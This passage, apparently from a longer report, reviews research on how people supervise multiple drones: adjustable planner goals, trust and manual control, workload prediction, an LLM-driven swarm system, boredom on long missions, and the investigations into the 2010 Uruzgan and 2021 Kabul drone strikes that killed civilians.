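The best rate for prompting the operator to replan also depends on the mission. In *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Maere and Clare (2010) reported that with more replanning, the vehicles destroyed more targets but tracked them less well. A commander who mainly wants to track targets should presumably prompt the operator less often than one who wants to destroy them.

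### Letting operators change the goals

Participants' complaints about the planner's priorities led Clare to let operators change the formula during a mission. Earlier researchers had mostly tried this with plans made in advance. In one such experiment, by Forest and others, six people scheduled several drones with instructions to hit valuable targets quickly. The plans scored best on value and speed when people could not change the formula. But people who could change it had also taken risk into account, so it is debatable whether their plans were worse. Participants trusted the planner more when they could adjust it.

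Clare and colleagues tested the idea under time pressure with 30 students and researchers, only one of whom had military experience. They divided the participants into three groups of ten. The first group had a fixed formula. The second could choose one of five goals at a time: covering new ground, doing the searches the operator had asked for, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets or saving fuel. The third could tick any combination of the five.

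A goal had a weight of 1 if the operator chose it and 0.05 if not. The exception was destroying targets, which had a weight of zero if not chosen, so that the planner would not plan attacks without permission.

Each participant completed two 20-minute missions. The orders stayed the same throughout one mission and changed every five minutes in the other. The first of the changing orders was to find new targets without attacking any, and the last was to destroy every hostile target.

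Letting people change the goals made no significant difference to how much ground the vehicles covered or how many targets they found, tracked and destroyed over a whole mission, but it did seem to help people keep track of events. Both groups that could change the goals were better than the fixed group at relabelling unknown targets when intelligence about them arrived. People with tick boxes also answered questions about the mission more accurately, although their lead over the fixed group was only borderline significant. In the mission with changing orders, they answered some messages faster than the fixed group, and they were no busier overall.

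The group limited to one goal at a time had more mixed results. They found the most targets in the first five minutes of the mission with changing orders, when only searching mattered. But they changed the goal about 28 times per mission, compared with 12 for the group with tick boxes, and four of the ten complained in writing about the restriction.

Three of them also destroyed a hostile target while their orders forbade it, which nobody in the other groups did. Even if the type of planner had no effect, all three violators would fall in the same group about 9 per cent of the time, so the evidence that this design caused the violations is suggestive at best. The researchers suspected that constantly changing the goal had made mistakes more likely, but could not rule out inexperience or poor training. The simulator required operators to approve every launch, so all three had approved an attack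 that their orders prohibited.

People with tick boxes rated their own performance and confidence highest, although the vehicles did no better under their control. This may make the design popular, but confidence without better results is a doubtful benefit when people should sometimes question the system. Control over the goals did not end the frustration either. One person with tick boxes wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things."

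The experiment did not test a case like the fog over the wood. The researchers chose the five goals to match the measures on which they judged the participants, so the list contained nearly everything that mattered in the experiment. An operator could tick "tracking" or "fuel" but would have had no box for a deadline the designers had not thought of. The results mainly show that people can switch between goals a designer has foreseen without becoming busier, which is useful but easier than handling unforeseen goals.

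### Outdoor flights

The simulated vehicles' sensors never missed a target or reported one that was not there. The laboratory also used its displays to control real small aircraft and ground vehicles, which are less reliable. It says its outdoor flights of several vehicles showed how an uncertain environment and vehicle failures, both of which the simulator left out, affect this kind of shared planning. However, a flight test with a few vehicles cannot replace an experiment with 30 participants.

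The laboratory made a more direct comparison with a single quadcopter, which people controlled from a smartphone after three minutes of training. They were about as good at finding locations outdoors as indoors, but slightly worse outdoors at identifying targets, which the researchers attributed to the camera's image quality and errors in satellite positioning. If such small errors occur on several drones at once, an operator will have more to check than in the simulator, and the planner will have less accurate information.

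### Trust and manual control

Operators who distrusted the planner in OPS-USERS could challenge its plans but could not steer a vehicle themselves. In *Modeling the Impact of Operator Trust on Performance in Multiple Robot Control* (2013), Gao, Clare and colleagues analysed a simulated urban search-and-rescue mission in which operators could also drive the robots by hand. Operators took over when they lost trust in the planner. Those who rarely did so performed worst. Those who took over most often reported a higher workload and performed no better than those who did so moderately.

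A likely reason is that the planner made some mistakes that a person could correct, and operators who rarely took over left them uncorrected. But an operator who is driving one robot is not supervising the others, so beyond a certain amount of manual control, losses with the other robots cancel out the gain from driving that one.

Gao and colleagues represented this with a system dynamics model, which simulates how quantities affect one another over time. The model has two feedback loops. In the first, operators see how well the robots perform, adjust their trust, and take more or less manual control, which changes the robots' performance. In the second, trust affects workload, and workload affects performance. An overloaded operator could therefore perform badly, blame the planner, take over more robots and become even more overloaded.

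A simplified version shows why the timing matters. Suppose trust and performance both run from 0 to 1, and each minute trust moves a fifth of the way towards the performance the operator sees. An operator starts with a trust of 0.8, and performance drops to 0.3. Trust falls to 0.7 after one minute and 0.62 after two, but takes five minutes to fall below 0.5. An operator who takes over only below 0.5 therefore gives the planner five minutes to do damage. One who takes over below 0.75 would act within a minute, but would also take over during short dips from which the planner might have recovered unaided.

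The full model reproduced the performance of three groups of operators to within 2.3 per cent. Because the researchers had based the model on findings from the same experiment, this close fit shows that the two loops can explain those results, but not that they would predict the performance of new operators. Participants also chose how often to take over. Those who rarely did may have been less skilled or less attentive to begin with, so telling them to intervene more might not have helped.

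The first loop also assumes that operators can see how well the system is doing. This may not hold for a swarm, a group of drones or robots that coordinate among themselves and that an operator commands as a group. *Predicting Trust in Human Control of Swarms via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Nam, Walker and colleagues, 2017) studied people who controlled a simulated swarm on a search mission, and found that they tended to base their decisions on the swarm's physical characteristics rather than its performance. An operator could therefore keep trusting a swarm that looks orderly while it searches the wrong place.

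Researchers have not settled on one model of trust. *Investigating the Impact of Trust in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2024) compared five ways of assigning tasks to teams of people and robots, one of which ignored trust. In the paper's own model, trust depended on the gap between how well people expected a robot to perform and how well it did, so people could gain trust in a mediocre robot and lose trust in a good one.

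### Inferring workload from behaviour

If software could detect that an operator was overloaded, it could hold back a prompt or pass some of the drones to a colleague. Questionnaires come too late for this because operators fill them in afterwards, so researchers have tried to infer an operator's state from what the operator does on the screen.

The MIT laboratory used hidden Markov models, which assume that an operator is always in one of several states that cannot be observed directly, such as searching the map or revising the schedule. Each state makes some actions more likely than others, so the model can infer the most probable state from a series of clicks. In the laboratory's tests, the best models came from algorithms that found the states without examples labelled by researchers. A later version also accounted for how long people stay in each state, and predicted what they would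 do next and for how long.

Such a model can flag behaviour that departs from the usual pattern. But an operator handling an unusual problem well may also depart from it, so a flag is a reason to look more closely rather than a sign of failure.

NASA researchers Chandarana, Shyr and Tyson tried to predict pilots' workload in *Predictive Model for Workload in Remote Operators During sUAS Contingency Scenarios*. They used data from ten pilots who each supervised 12 simulated food-delivery drones over San Diego. In each 15-minute session, two temporary no-fly zones appeared, and the pilot had to reroute the two or four drones that each zone affected. Because of the COVID-19 pandemic, the pilots took part remotely and gave spoken instructions to a researcher, who operated the controls.

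The model predicted whether a pilot would rate a session above or below the median on four of the six parts of NASA's workload questionnaire, using measures such as how long the pilot took to send the first new route and how many changes followed. Ratings on the other two parts, physical demand and the pilot's own performance, varied too little to model.

| Rating | Correct predictions | Errors |
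|---|---|---|
| Effort | 76.3% | 23.7% |
| Mental demand | 74.7% | 25.3% |
| Time pressure | 65.6% | 34.4% |
| Frustration | 64.3% | 35.7% |

The model predicted better than guessing, which would be right about half the time. The time to the first new route helped predict all four ratings. This fits Cummings and Mitchell's argument that an operator who turns to a drone must first work out what it is doing.

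The real error rates are probably higher than these. For each rating, the researchers tried every combination of seven measures, each with nine ways of dividing the data, and reported the most accurate of the 1,143 versions. Some of that accuracy will be luck. They also divided the data at random, so the model could be trained on some of a pilot's responses and tested on others from the same pilot. It may be less accurate for a new pilot.

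Chandarana and colleagues hope eventually to use such predictions during flights to suggest when an operator should hand over some drones. Even 75 per cent accuracy would be too low for that. If operators are overloaded for ten minutes in every 100, and the model is right 75 per cent of the time whether or not they are overloaded, it will correctly flag 7.5 of the overloaded minutes and wrongly flag 22.5 of the other 90. Three-quarters of its warnings would be false, and operators would soon learn to ignore them.

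An accurate warning would help only if it led to a useful response. In another MIT experiment, 48 people worked in pairs to control 24 simulated robots. When someone spent too long on one robot, the software either suggested moving to another or forced the switch. Overall, these interventions neither improved nor reduced performance.

### Missions from a written sentence

Tick boxes limit an operator to the goals that a designer has listed. Playbook, an earlier system, had a similar limitation because operators called up ready-made "plays" for common tasks. With a language model, an operator can instead type the goal in ordinary words. Several systems had already turned a written request into a route for a single drone, and *UAV-SwarmAgent* (Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues, 2026) extended this to up to five drones.

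The operator might write that some houses need checking because one could be on fire. A language model at the ground station identifies what to inspect and has a vision model mark up to 15 points on an old aerial map. The operator sees these points before the drones leave. A fixed program then divides the points among the drones so that the longest route is as short as possible. Each drone takes a picture every 16 metres, and a small onboard model flags the picture if it probably shows a fire.

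The route program is fixed because of an error in a prototype, where the language model wrote that part of the code too. One model silently changed the scale of the coordinates, which shifted every route. The instruction was clear and the program ran, but the drones would have flown to the wrong places, which is a new kind of planning error for operators to catch.

In 255 simulated missions with fires, road collisions and oil spills, the drones found the incident 244 times, or 95.7 per cent. In five of the 11 failures, the system had marked no point near the incident. In the other six, a drone flew over it but did not report it. Results differed little among the three language models.

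Extra drones helped less than one might expect. The average flying time in seconds with *N* drones was roughly

flying time = 332 + 174 / *N*.

Most of the 332 seconds is spent on the trip to the area and back, which every drone has to make. Adding a second drone saves 87 seconds, half the maximum possible saving, while adding a fifth drone saves only about nine. A commander could use such a formula to avoid sending drones that save little time but add more pictures to check.

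The operator writes a sentence of the same length for five drones as for one, but takes longer to check the pictures. A typical mission returned 37 pictures. The median share of false alarms, pictures that showed no incident, was 43 per cent in the wildfire missions and 5 per cent in the oil spill missions. A mission counted as a success if at least one picture showed the incident, even if the operator would have had to find it among dozens of others.

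Sautenkov and colleagues make clear that no operator took part in the tests. The tests did not measure workload, how long people would take to check the pictures, or whether they would notice a missing point on the map. They used one fixed request for each type of incident, which left out the vague or mistaken instructions that real people write. Every mission contained an incident, although an operator who sends drones to check on a village will usually find nothing wrong. The number of false alarms on those uneventful flights will strongly affect whether the operator still looks carefully at the next alarm.

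This system probably couldn't handle the fog over the wood either. A language model could interpret a sentence about the fog, but the program that plans the routes uses only distance and can't account for a deadline. The researchers plan to compare written instructions with planning by hand, measuring planning time, workload and how many errors people catch.

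## Boredom and inattention on long missions, 2006 to 2026

The planning experiments kept people busy for 20 minutes or less at a time. A Predator crew's shift can last 12 hours, and for much of it the aircraft may circle a single house while the crew wait for somebody to come out. Even when the automation works and nothing happens, the operator has to stay ready to respond.

In a 2006 Air Force study of shift work among Predator crews, 92 per cent of pilots reported "moderate" to "total" boredom, according to Hart (2010), in *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, a master's thesis from Cummings's laboratory. Hart does not give the number of pilots. One former attack pilot who had moved to Predators complained that highly trained people "can only eat so many peanut M&Ms". The researchers, who had set out to study fatigue, linked the boredom to slower responses and poorer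 morale. Even a four-hour shift left crews tired and bored, so limiting flying time was a poor safeguard.

Fatigue comes mainly from a chronic lack of sleep, so better shift patterns should reduce it. They may do much less for boredom, since a well-rested pilot can still get bored watching a house where nothing moves. Lawrence Spinetta, a former Predator squadron commander, said in MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag* that crews might watch a suspected hiding place for days, weeks or even months. The work depends on attention to detail, which he said "can go out the window when boredom sets in".

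### Why attention fades

In psychology, vigilance is a person's readiness to notice small changes that come at unpredictable times. It tends to decline during a long watch. In two studies of simulated air traffic control that Hart describes, people took longer to spot aircraft on conflicting courses, and missed more of them, as a two-hour session went on. Pilots on board an aircraft can lose vigilance too. In 2009 the pilots of a Northwest Airlines flight overshot their destination by 150 miles.

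Researchers disagree about what causes the decline. Some think watching is hard work that uses up mental resources faster than the brain restores them. In one experiment, blood flow to the brain fell steadily as people kept watch. Others think people withdraw their attention because they have too little to do. *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber et al., 2019) describes a related dispute over whether laboratory conditions are partly responsible for the decline. Peter Hancock blames experimental displays that are dull and leave people with no sense of control, problems that real workplaces need not have. Joel Warm and his colleagues argue that automation turns operators into monitors however good the display is, and they found a decline in their own drone study.

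The disagreement affects the choice of remedy. An exhausted operator needs a rest, while an idle one might do better with more work.

Textbooks often draw the relation between workload and performance as an upside-down U, called the Yerkes-Dodson curve after a 1908 study of arousal and learning. Performance is best at moderate workload and falls when workload is very low or very high. The Tomahawk experiments and others supported the fall at high workload, but there was little evidence about low workload for people supervising several drones. A study of American air traffic controllers had found that many errors of planning and attention occurred in light, simple traffic. Controllers may simply have spent most of their time in light traffic, so the finding does not show that an hour of light traffic is riskier than an hour of heavy traffic.

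### Four hours with very little to do

Hart tested operators under low workload with OPS-USERS, the simulator from the planning experiments. She slowed the vehicles to a tenth of their usual speed, so that crossing the map took nearly an hour. Operators had only four targets to find in four hours, and a new one became detectable each hour. The planner prompted the operator for approval every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on the group.

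Thirty-nine people took part, three at a time, in a mock control room, but software crashes ruined the data from nine of them. The remaining 30 were aged between 19 and 32, and 43 per cent had military experience. Each had a second screen to use as they liked, and they could also read, eat, talk or use their phones. They received $125, and the best performer won a $250 gift card.

Hart filmed the participants and sorted their time into three states. Attention was "directed" when a person only watched or used the simulator, "divided" when they kept their eyes on it while doing something else, such as eating, and "distracted" when they were not looking at it. On average, participants spent 34 per cent of the session directed, 22 per cent divided and 44 per cent distracted. Most of the distraction came from phones, email, homework and books rather than conversation. Individuals ranged from 7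 to 79 per cent distracted.

Directed attention took up a little under half of the first hour, about a third of the second, and just over a quarter of the third. It did not fall further in the fourth.

The tasks that the mission required took only about four and a half minutes of the four hours, but people spent about 27 minutes on tasks because they made work for themselves. The average participant asked for some 190 new plans beyond those the computer prompted, or one every 76 seconds. People prompted every 30 minutes ended up just as busy as those prompted every ten. (MIT News gives the required share of time as 5 per cent, but Hart measured less than 2 per cent.)

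*Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, by Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues (2013), appears to report the same experiment. They write in the abstract that reaction times "generally decreased" over the four hours, as did people's ability to direct their attention. Taken literally, this means people responded faster as they paid less attention. That is possible, because they were getting more practice and because chat messages came with a sound and a flashing box that could alert someone who was reading. But the phrase may also be a mistaken way of saying that reactions got worse. Hart's thesis doesn't show which reading is right, because it gives only averages for the whole session: 8.6 seconds to respond to a prompt for a new plan, 19 to answer a chat question and 21 to set up a search that headquarters had asked for. The experiment is therefore poor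 evidence on whether boredom slows reactions.

### How distracted people scored well

Hart scored people on how many targets they found and destroyed, and how quickly. The table shows how the eight best spent their time.

| Rank | Directed | Divided | Distracted | Busy with tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 13% | 12% | 15% |
| 2 | 45% | 18% | 37% | 15% |
| 3 | 51% | 26% | 23% | 16% |
| 4 | 31% | 26% | 43% | 7% |
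| 5 | 56% | 9% | 35% | 13% |
| 6 | 21% | 9% | 70% | 12% |
| 7 | 17% | 15% | 69% | 9% |
| 8 | 41% | 23% | 36% | 17% |

The winner was a 19-year-old student with no military experience who did not play video games. She hardly spoke for four hours and kept her eyes on the simulator, while one of the others in the room slept for nearly half an hour.

The runner-up did almost as well in a completely different way. He spent about two hours in a political argument with his back to the screen, but turned round to check on his vehicles about 42 times an hour. The woman he was arguing with also broke off whenever he did, but she looked at a project on her laptop instead and did not reach the top eight. (Accounts of the runner-up vary. Mastracchio and colleagues have him distracted for almost a third of the time, and a later paper from the laboratory gives 45 per cent, apparently by swapping Hart's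 figures for his directed and distracted time.)

The laboratory concluded that operators can manage distraction if they switch back to the task often enough, but this conclusion rests largely on one man. Hart picked out the best performers afterwards and looked for what they had in common, but did not report how often the worst performers checked their screens. Luck must also have affected the results because there were so few targets, and Hart acknowledges that the hidden targets did not behave identically for everyone.

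Frequent checking also suits some tasks much better than others. If the runner-up's glances were short and evenly spaced, they came about 86 seconds apart, so he would have taken 43 seconds on average to notice an event that made no sound. That delay hardly matters when a vehicle takes an hour to cross the map. But if he had 15 seconds to veto an attack and no audible alert, he would have looked in time in only about one case in six.

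### Did idleness lower performance?

Hart concluded that low workload did not necessarily lower performance, which seems to conflict with the steep fall in attention. She compared her participants with people who had done a much busier ten-minute version of the mission. The quiet version produced both the best and the worst results. More than a third of her participants destroyed every hostile target, which nobody did in the busy version. However, five of her participants destroyed none, whereas everyone in the busy version destroyed at least one.

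The two missions were not equally difficult, though. The quiet one had two hostile targets in four hours, and the busy one had five in ten minutes. Hart's three groups also made themselves equally busy, so she could not compare performance at different levels of low workload. In her conclusion she rejects the Yerkes-Dodson curve's prediction for low workload, but the evidence better supports her more cautious statement that the design neither confirmed nor refuted it.

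Attention did seem to help in the quiet mission. The people who did best at destroying targets were distracted for 41 per cent of the time on average, and those who did worst for 56 per cent. The correlation between directed attention and overall score was a modest 0.37, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Average scores were decent despite the fall in attention because the vehicles flew, searched and tracked targets by themselves, and hardly anything needed a quick response. People could therefore miss a great deal without losing points. For a commander, the spread of results is more worrying than the average, since about one person in six destroyed neither hostile target.

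Hart's mission also had no emergency. Another study from the Humans and Automation Laboratory, by Thornburg, Peterse and Liu (2012), tested something closer to one. Thirty-six people each spent four hours in a simulated nuclear control room and had to respond to an alarm. The researchers varied when the alarm came and whether the room contained distractions. People performed better without distractions, and the length of the idle period before the alarm also affected their performance.

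This is a different job from supervising drones, but it tests how people handle the sudden change from idleness to urgent work, which is what matters most on a quiet armed mission. The operator has to look up, work out what has happened and choose a response in time. Permitting distraction seems reasonable when work can wait a minute or two, but much riskier when an alarm needs an immediate answer.

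### Alerts by sound and touch

If the runner-up succeeded by checking regularly, automated alerts might get other people to check regularly too. Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues, in *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, gave nine MIT students headphones that played a chime like a doorbell. The chimes became more and less frequent in a regular cycle, whatever was happening in the mission. Each student did one four-hour session with the chimes and one without, on different days.

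The chimes made no significant difference to scores, attention or workload, though scores were slightly lower with them. The students hardly needed reminding, as they spent 64 per cent of the time directed and only 12 per cent distracted. Some found it confusing to be told to pay attention when they were already working. It is unclear why they were so much more attentive than Hart's participants, but they scored low on a questionnaire about how easily they get bored, and they were better paid, receiving $400 for two sessions.

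Attention rose and fell with the chimes for only one of the nine students, who was also the most distracted. Mkrtchyan and colleagues suggest that alerts might help distracted operators. His score was above the group's average with the chimes and below it without them, but it was lower with the chimes than without them, possibly because that was his first session. Testing nine people would also produce at least one statistically significant correlation by chance more than a third of the time. The experiment barely supports the suggestion, though it is worth testing on people who get bored easily.

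An alert tied to an event can show an operator where to look, unlike a chime on a timer, which carries no information about the mission. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, tested such alerts with a vest containing 40 small vibrating motors. Eighteen people at Cranfield University supervised a simulated self-driving car and a simulated drone. After about ten quiet seconds, up to three other vehicles closed in, and the participant had to report how many there were, where they came from and in what order. A vibration on the back indicated each vehicle's direction. For the drone, vibrations on the chest or abdomen also indicated whether the other aircraft was above or below.

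Each person did the task with screens alone, with the vest alone and with both, then rated their awareness and workload. The awareness score adds ratings of available attention and understanding, and subtracts ratings of how demanding the situation was. For the drone, the score averaged 16.0 with screens alone and 21.5 with the vest, with or without screens. The vest did not increase workload. Supervising the drone was harder than supervising the car, though threats to the drone could come from 14 positions at three heights and threats to the car from only eight, all at one height.

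These results are encouraging for the design of alerts but provide little evidence about boredom. Each trial was short, the session included regular breaks, and a beep announced the danger in every condition, including the one with only screens. The participants rated their own awareness, and the paper does not report whether their answers were more accurate or faster with the vest. The simulation also had the exact location of every threat, whereas a real drone's sensors would miss some threats and produce false alarms. Still, someone looking at a phone can feel a vibration, so it would be sensible to repeat the experiment three hours into a dull shift.

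### More work, different people or shorter watches

Hart's participants countered boredom by inventing work, and those who did more of it found and destroyed targets faster. The extra work may not have been the cause, since attentive people probably look for more to do. For each additional percentage point of time that someone spent on tasks, the vehicles also tracked targets for about 0.6 percentage points less of the time, apparently because the operator's interventions delayed the automatic planner. Hart suggested that the computer hand real tasks back to the operator during quiet periods, which seems better than leaving people to interfere with a planner that is working well.

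Operators could also be chosen by personality. Cummings told MIT News that conscientiousness was common among the top performers in the four-hour study. Hart's thesis describes no personality test and recommends one for any repeat, so it is unclear when participants took one. Among Mkrtchyan's nine students, conscientiousness was only marginally related to scores, and only in the session without chimes. The best and worst performers were equally prone to boredom. Cummings also cautioned that conscientious people might be good at watching a nuclear reactor but might hesitate to fire a weapon. Such hesitation would be a fault in some situations but part of a supervisor's job in others.

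Hart also found that regular video-game players did worse at destroying hostile targets, and thought this might be because they were used to constant stimulation. Six of her eight top performers were not regular players, but about two-thirds of all her participants were not regular players, so chance would put about five such people in the top eight.

None of these experiments tried rotating operators. Directed attention dropped by 13 percentage points in the second hour of Hart's study, so a rotation meant to prevent the decline would probably have to change operators about every hour. Two people could alternate through a 12-hour shift, but that would double the staff, which the automation was supposed to reduce, and add 11 handovers. At each handover, the new operator has to learn what the drones are doing and what the last operator was worried about, and something may happen before they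 catch up.

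## Wrong strikes by fully crewed drones, 2010 to 2021

Shorter watches help only if a crew isn't paying enough attention. In Afghanistan in February 2010, and again in August 2021, US forces followed civilians by drone for hours, with many people watching, and then killed them. In both cases people, not software, picked the target after looking at the video and deciding that they were seeing fighters.

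Far more is known about the first attack, because in 2011, after a court challenge, US Central Command released over 2,000 pages of the Army's investigation, with parts blacked out. The Air Force's report on the second attack is still classified, apart from a one-page summary and what the lead investigator told reporters.

### Three vehicles in Uruzgan

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, 12 US Special Forces soldiers and about 50 Afghan soldiers and police landed at Khod, a village in Uruzgan province, to look for a bomb factory. Their orders barred them from searching before 6.15 am. While they waited, they listened to Taliban radio messages calling fighters together for an attack. At 4.54 a gunship overhead found vehicles with their headlights on, five or six kilometres away. The passengers were villagers travelling to jobs, university and medical appointments.

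The geographer Derek Gregory uses the Army's file to reconstruct what happened next. His essay appears on his site, Geographical Imaginations, as *Under Afghan Skies (1)*, *Under Afghan Skies (2)* (2020) and *Under Afghan Skies (3)*. The gunship, low on fuel, left at 5.34, and a Predator took over the watch. The table shows who was then following the convoy.

| Who | What they could see | Whom they could reach |
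|---|---|---|
| Predator crew in Nevada | The best available video | Khod by radio, the others mostly by text chat |
| Video analysts in Florida | The same video, less sharp | The crew and Kandahar by chat, but not Khod |
| Ground commander and air controller at Khod | No video and no chat | The crew by radio, Kandahar by satellite |
| Operations centre at Kandahar | Video on a large screen, chat and maps | The crew by chat, Khod by satellite |
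| Helicopter crews | No drone video | The air controller by radio |

The ground commander, who had the authority to order an attack, depended on what his air controller heard from the Predator's pilot. The commander had left his portable video receiver behind, partly because he knew that analysts were watching on a better screen. The pilot did not know this.

The crew's view was also poor. The infrared picture showed people as warm shapes, and the camera's narrow field of view usually covered only the front pickup and part of the second vehicle. Gregory points out that everyone in the pickup was male; the women and children were in the other two vehicles.

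At 5.12, three minutes after the Predator crew found the first vehicle, the air controller radioed the aircraft that the vehicles and everyone with them had to be destroyed. The ground commander held back because the vehicles were too far away and nobody had positively identified weapons. Over the next three hours, the crew and the controller interpreted almost everything the camera showed as hostile.

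| Time | What they saw | What they made of it |
|---|---|---|
| About 5.35 | Cold patches on the passengers' chests | Clothing wrapped around weapons |
| 5.41 | An apparent scuffle as people got back in | Possible use of human shields |
| 6.17 | Passengers praying at dawn | Something the Taliban do |
| About 6.55 | The vehicles turning west after US jets flew over | Perhaps a move to outflank the soldiers |
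| After 7.30 | No rifles in sight during a long stop for repairs | Weapons left in the vehicles |

The analysts supplied evidence against this story, but much of it did not reach Khod intact. At 5.36 they reported a child beside one of the vehicles, and two minutes later they reported two. The crew objected angrily, and the pilot told the air controller there were "two possible children", although the analysts' messages, as later read out to the investigators, did not include the word "possible". The analysts also made mistakes. In a later count they reported no women, and they eventually reported one adolescent instead of two children. The controller replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous.

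At 7.10 the analysts wrote that the vehicles seemed to be leaving the area. They then added that the vehicles were too far from the soldiers to be outflanking them. The pilot never passed this on. He later told investigators that he had made the "most conservative call", meaning the one that best protected the soldiers.

Meanwhile, the reported threat grew as other people relayed it. At 5.36, the same minute a child was first reported, the log at Kandahar recorded 43 to 55 people "carrying weapons". According to the Army's report, observers positively identified only three weapons during the entire surveillance, and these may have been the same weapon seen three times. The ground commander had asked for aircraft as a precaution, but the request reached the helicopter base as a call for help from troops under fire. The helicopter crews took off believing that 35 to 50 Taliban with heavy weapons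 were closing in on the soldiers.

### Who could have stopped it

Soon after 8 am, a military lawyer at Kandahar read the messages, watched the video and asked how far the convoy was from Khod. The convoy was 12.8 kilometres away in a straight line and had been moving further away. He advised that there were not enough grounds for an airstrike. A colonel at Bagram, the next headquarters up, had telephoned to press for one, mistakenly believing that the vehicles were approaching. The officers at Kandahar decided instead to send other helicopters to stop the convoy and search it.

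Nobody told the ground commander, who had heard more Taliban messages about fighters joining up and concluded that the convoy was about to complete an encirclement. He cleared the helicopters to attack, and they fired missiles and rockets into the vehicles, by then about 15 kilometres from Khod. The commander said afterwards that he had told Kandahar what he was about to do. The investigators could not check this because their transcripts of his reports stopped at 6.50. The duty officer at Kandahar insisted that he would have stopped the attack if he had known about it.

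Several other people could have prevented the strike much earlier. The pilot could have passed on the analysts' message that the vehicles were leaving. The night duty officer at Kandahar, who had been in the job for three weeks with little training, could have woken one of the three senior officers who were asleep. Once Kandahar had decided on a search, someone could have called Khod with an order to wait. But the soldiers had probably switched off their satellite radio to save its batteries. Kandahar would have had to write to the Predator crew, which had kept back the analysts' message, and the crew's pilot would have had to radio the controller and ask the commander to turn on his phone.

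U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) gives the official toll as up to 23 dead and 12 injured. Campaigner David Swanson reports that survivors counted 23 dead, while the U.S. military counted only 15 or 16. The higher figure seems more accurate because the Army paid compensation for 23 deaths.

Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, found that the drone crew had reported inaccurately and had "ignored or downplayed" signs that the convoy was not an attacking force. He also found that the command posts worked badly and failed to give the ground commander the evidence he needed to correct his mistake. General Stanley McChrystal, the commander in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers and admonished two more. An Army investigation could not recommend punishing an Air Force crew, so McChrystal asked the Air Force to examine the crew's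 actions.

### A white Corolla in Kabul

The second strike came on 29 August 2021, in the last days of the US withdrawal. A suicide bomber had just killed 13 American troops and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport, and US forces expected another attack. According to Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes*, a strike cell in Qatar wrongly identified an aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi, as a threat and followed him as he drove around Kabul. The surveillance lasted eight hours. The team thought his white Toyota Corolla matched intelligence about an imminent attack. They believed it held Islamic State fighters and explosives, and wanted to hit it before it got closer to the airport. The New York Times later found that the containers Ahmadi and his colleagues had loaded into the car held water.

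The missile killed Ahmadi at his family's home, along with two other men and seven children, the youngest of whom was two years old. The official and independent counts agree for this strike, and the Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC) published the names of all ten people.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the attack with a team that interviewed 29 people. Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021) quotes his conclusion that the attack resulted from "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". He found no crime and called it an honest mistake. CBS News reported that he also found a child was visible in the video two minutes before the launch, but nobody had noticed at the time.

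Two minutes is long enough to call off a launch, so anyone in the cell who had seen the child could presumably have tried. It is less clear who could have stopped the attack earlier in the day. Said did not publish the intelligence that first led the team to Ahmadi (The Intercept, 2021), so outsiders cannot tell whether it was strong but misleading evidence or a vague description that would have fitted many cars.

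### Overload, bias, haste and divided responsibility

Information overload came up more than any other explanation in later discussion of Uruzgan. The Predator crew had to follow the video, an intercom, the radio and several chat windows at once. In 2011 The New York Times quoted a senior officer, briefed on the inquiry, who accepted "information overload" as a description of what had gone wrong. The military did not include it in the official findings it announced in 2010, or in those it published about Kabul.

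Overload may well have made everything harder, but it is a poor explanation for the lost evidence in Uruzgan. The crew read the messages about children and disputed them. They also had time for long debates about whether one vehicle was a Ford, a Jeep or a Toyota. The man with the authority to attack had too little information, hardly any of which reached him except through one radio. Sending the crew fewer messages would not have helped him.

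Confirmation bias means reading new evidence as support for what one already believes. Said named it as a cause of the Kabul strike. McHale judged the Uruzgan crew more harshly, finding that their "desire to go kinetic", meaning to use force, had distorted their reports. One of his investigators counted 19 passages in the crew's conversation that leaned towards confirming the target, and 13 in which they altered the analysts' assessments to fit. Their squadron commander replied that the crew had only been grumbling among themselves, and that the air controller had been pressing for an attack before they arrived. Gregory thinks both sides had a point, since the crew embellished the story of a Taliban convoy and never questioned it, but did not invent it.

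Such a story can grow without any real evidence. Suppose an observer starts with even odds that a convoy is hostile, then sees six things that each seem twice as likely from fighters as from civilians. The odds rise to 2⁶, or 64 to 1. But if civilians would do each thing just as often, the odds should still be even. Most Afghan travellers would pray at dawn, and frightened ones would post a lookout. Combining sightings this way also works only if they are independent. According to the Army's report, the analysts made only one weapon sighting that the crew had not prompted, so their agreement with the crew was weaker evidence than it seemed.

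Haste mattered more in Kabul than in Uruzgan. According to Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*, Said stressed that he had weeks to review data that the strike team had to digest in hours. In Uruzgan, the ground commander thought the convoy could reach him in 15 to 20 minutes, while an officer at Kandahar estimated 35 to 45 minutes and two of the helicopter airmen estimated two or three hours. McHale praised the commander for his patience. Much of the pressure the commander felt came from the mistaken belief that the vehicles were on their way to attack him.

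Investigators of both strikes found that responsibility was spread across many people. Said described the Kabul strike as an "aggregate process breakdown", according to Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021). In Uruzgan, each person could assume that someone else was checking. The analysts relied on the crew to pass on their doubts, the crew left the legal judgement to the ground commander, and the commander relied on the analysts to tell the crew what was in the vehicles. Critics have mostly blamed the crew. Gregory thinks this is partly because they worked from the radio and cockpit transcript that the Los Angeles Times published in 2011, which contains almost nothing of what happened at Kandahar or Bagram.

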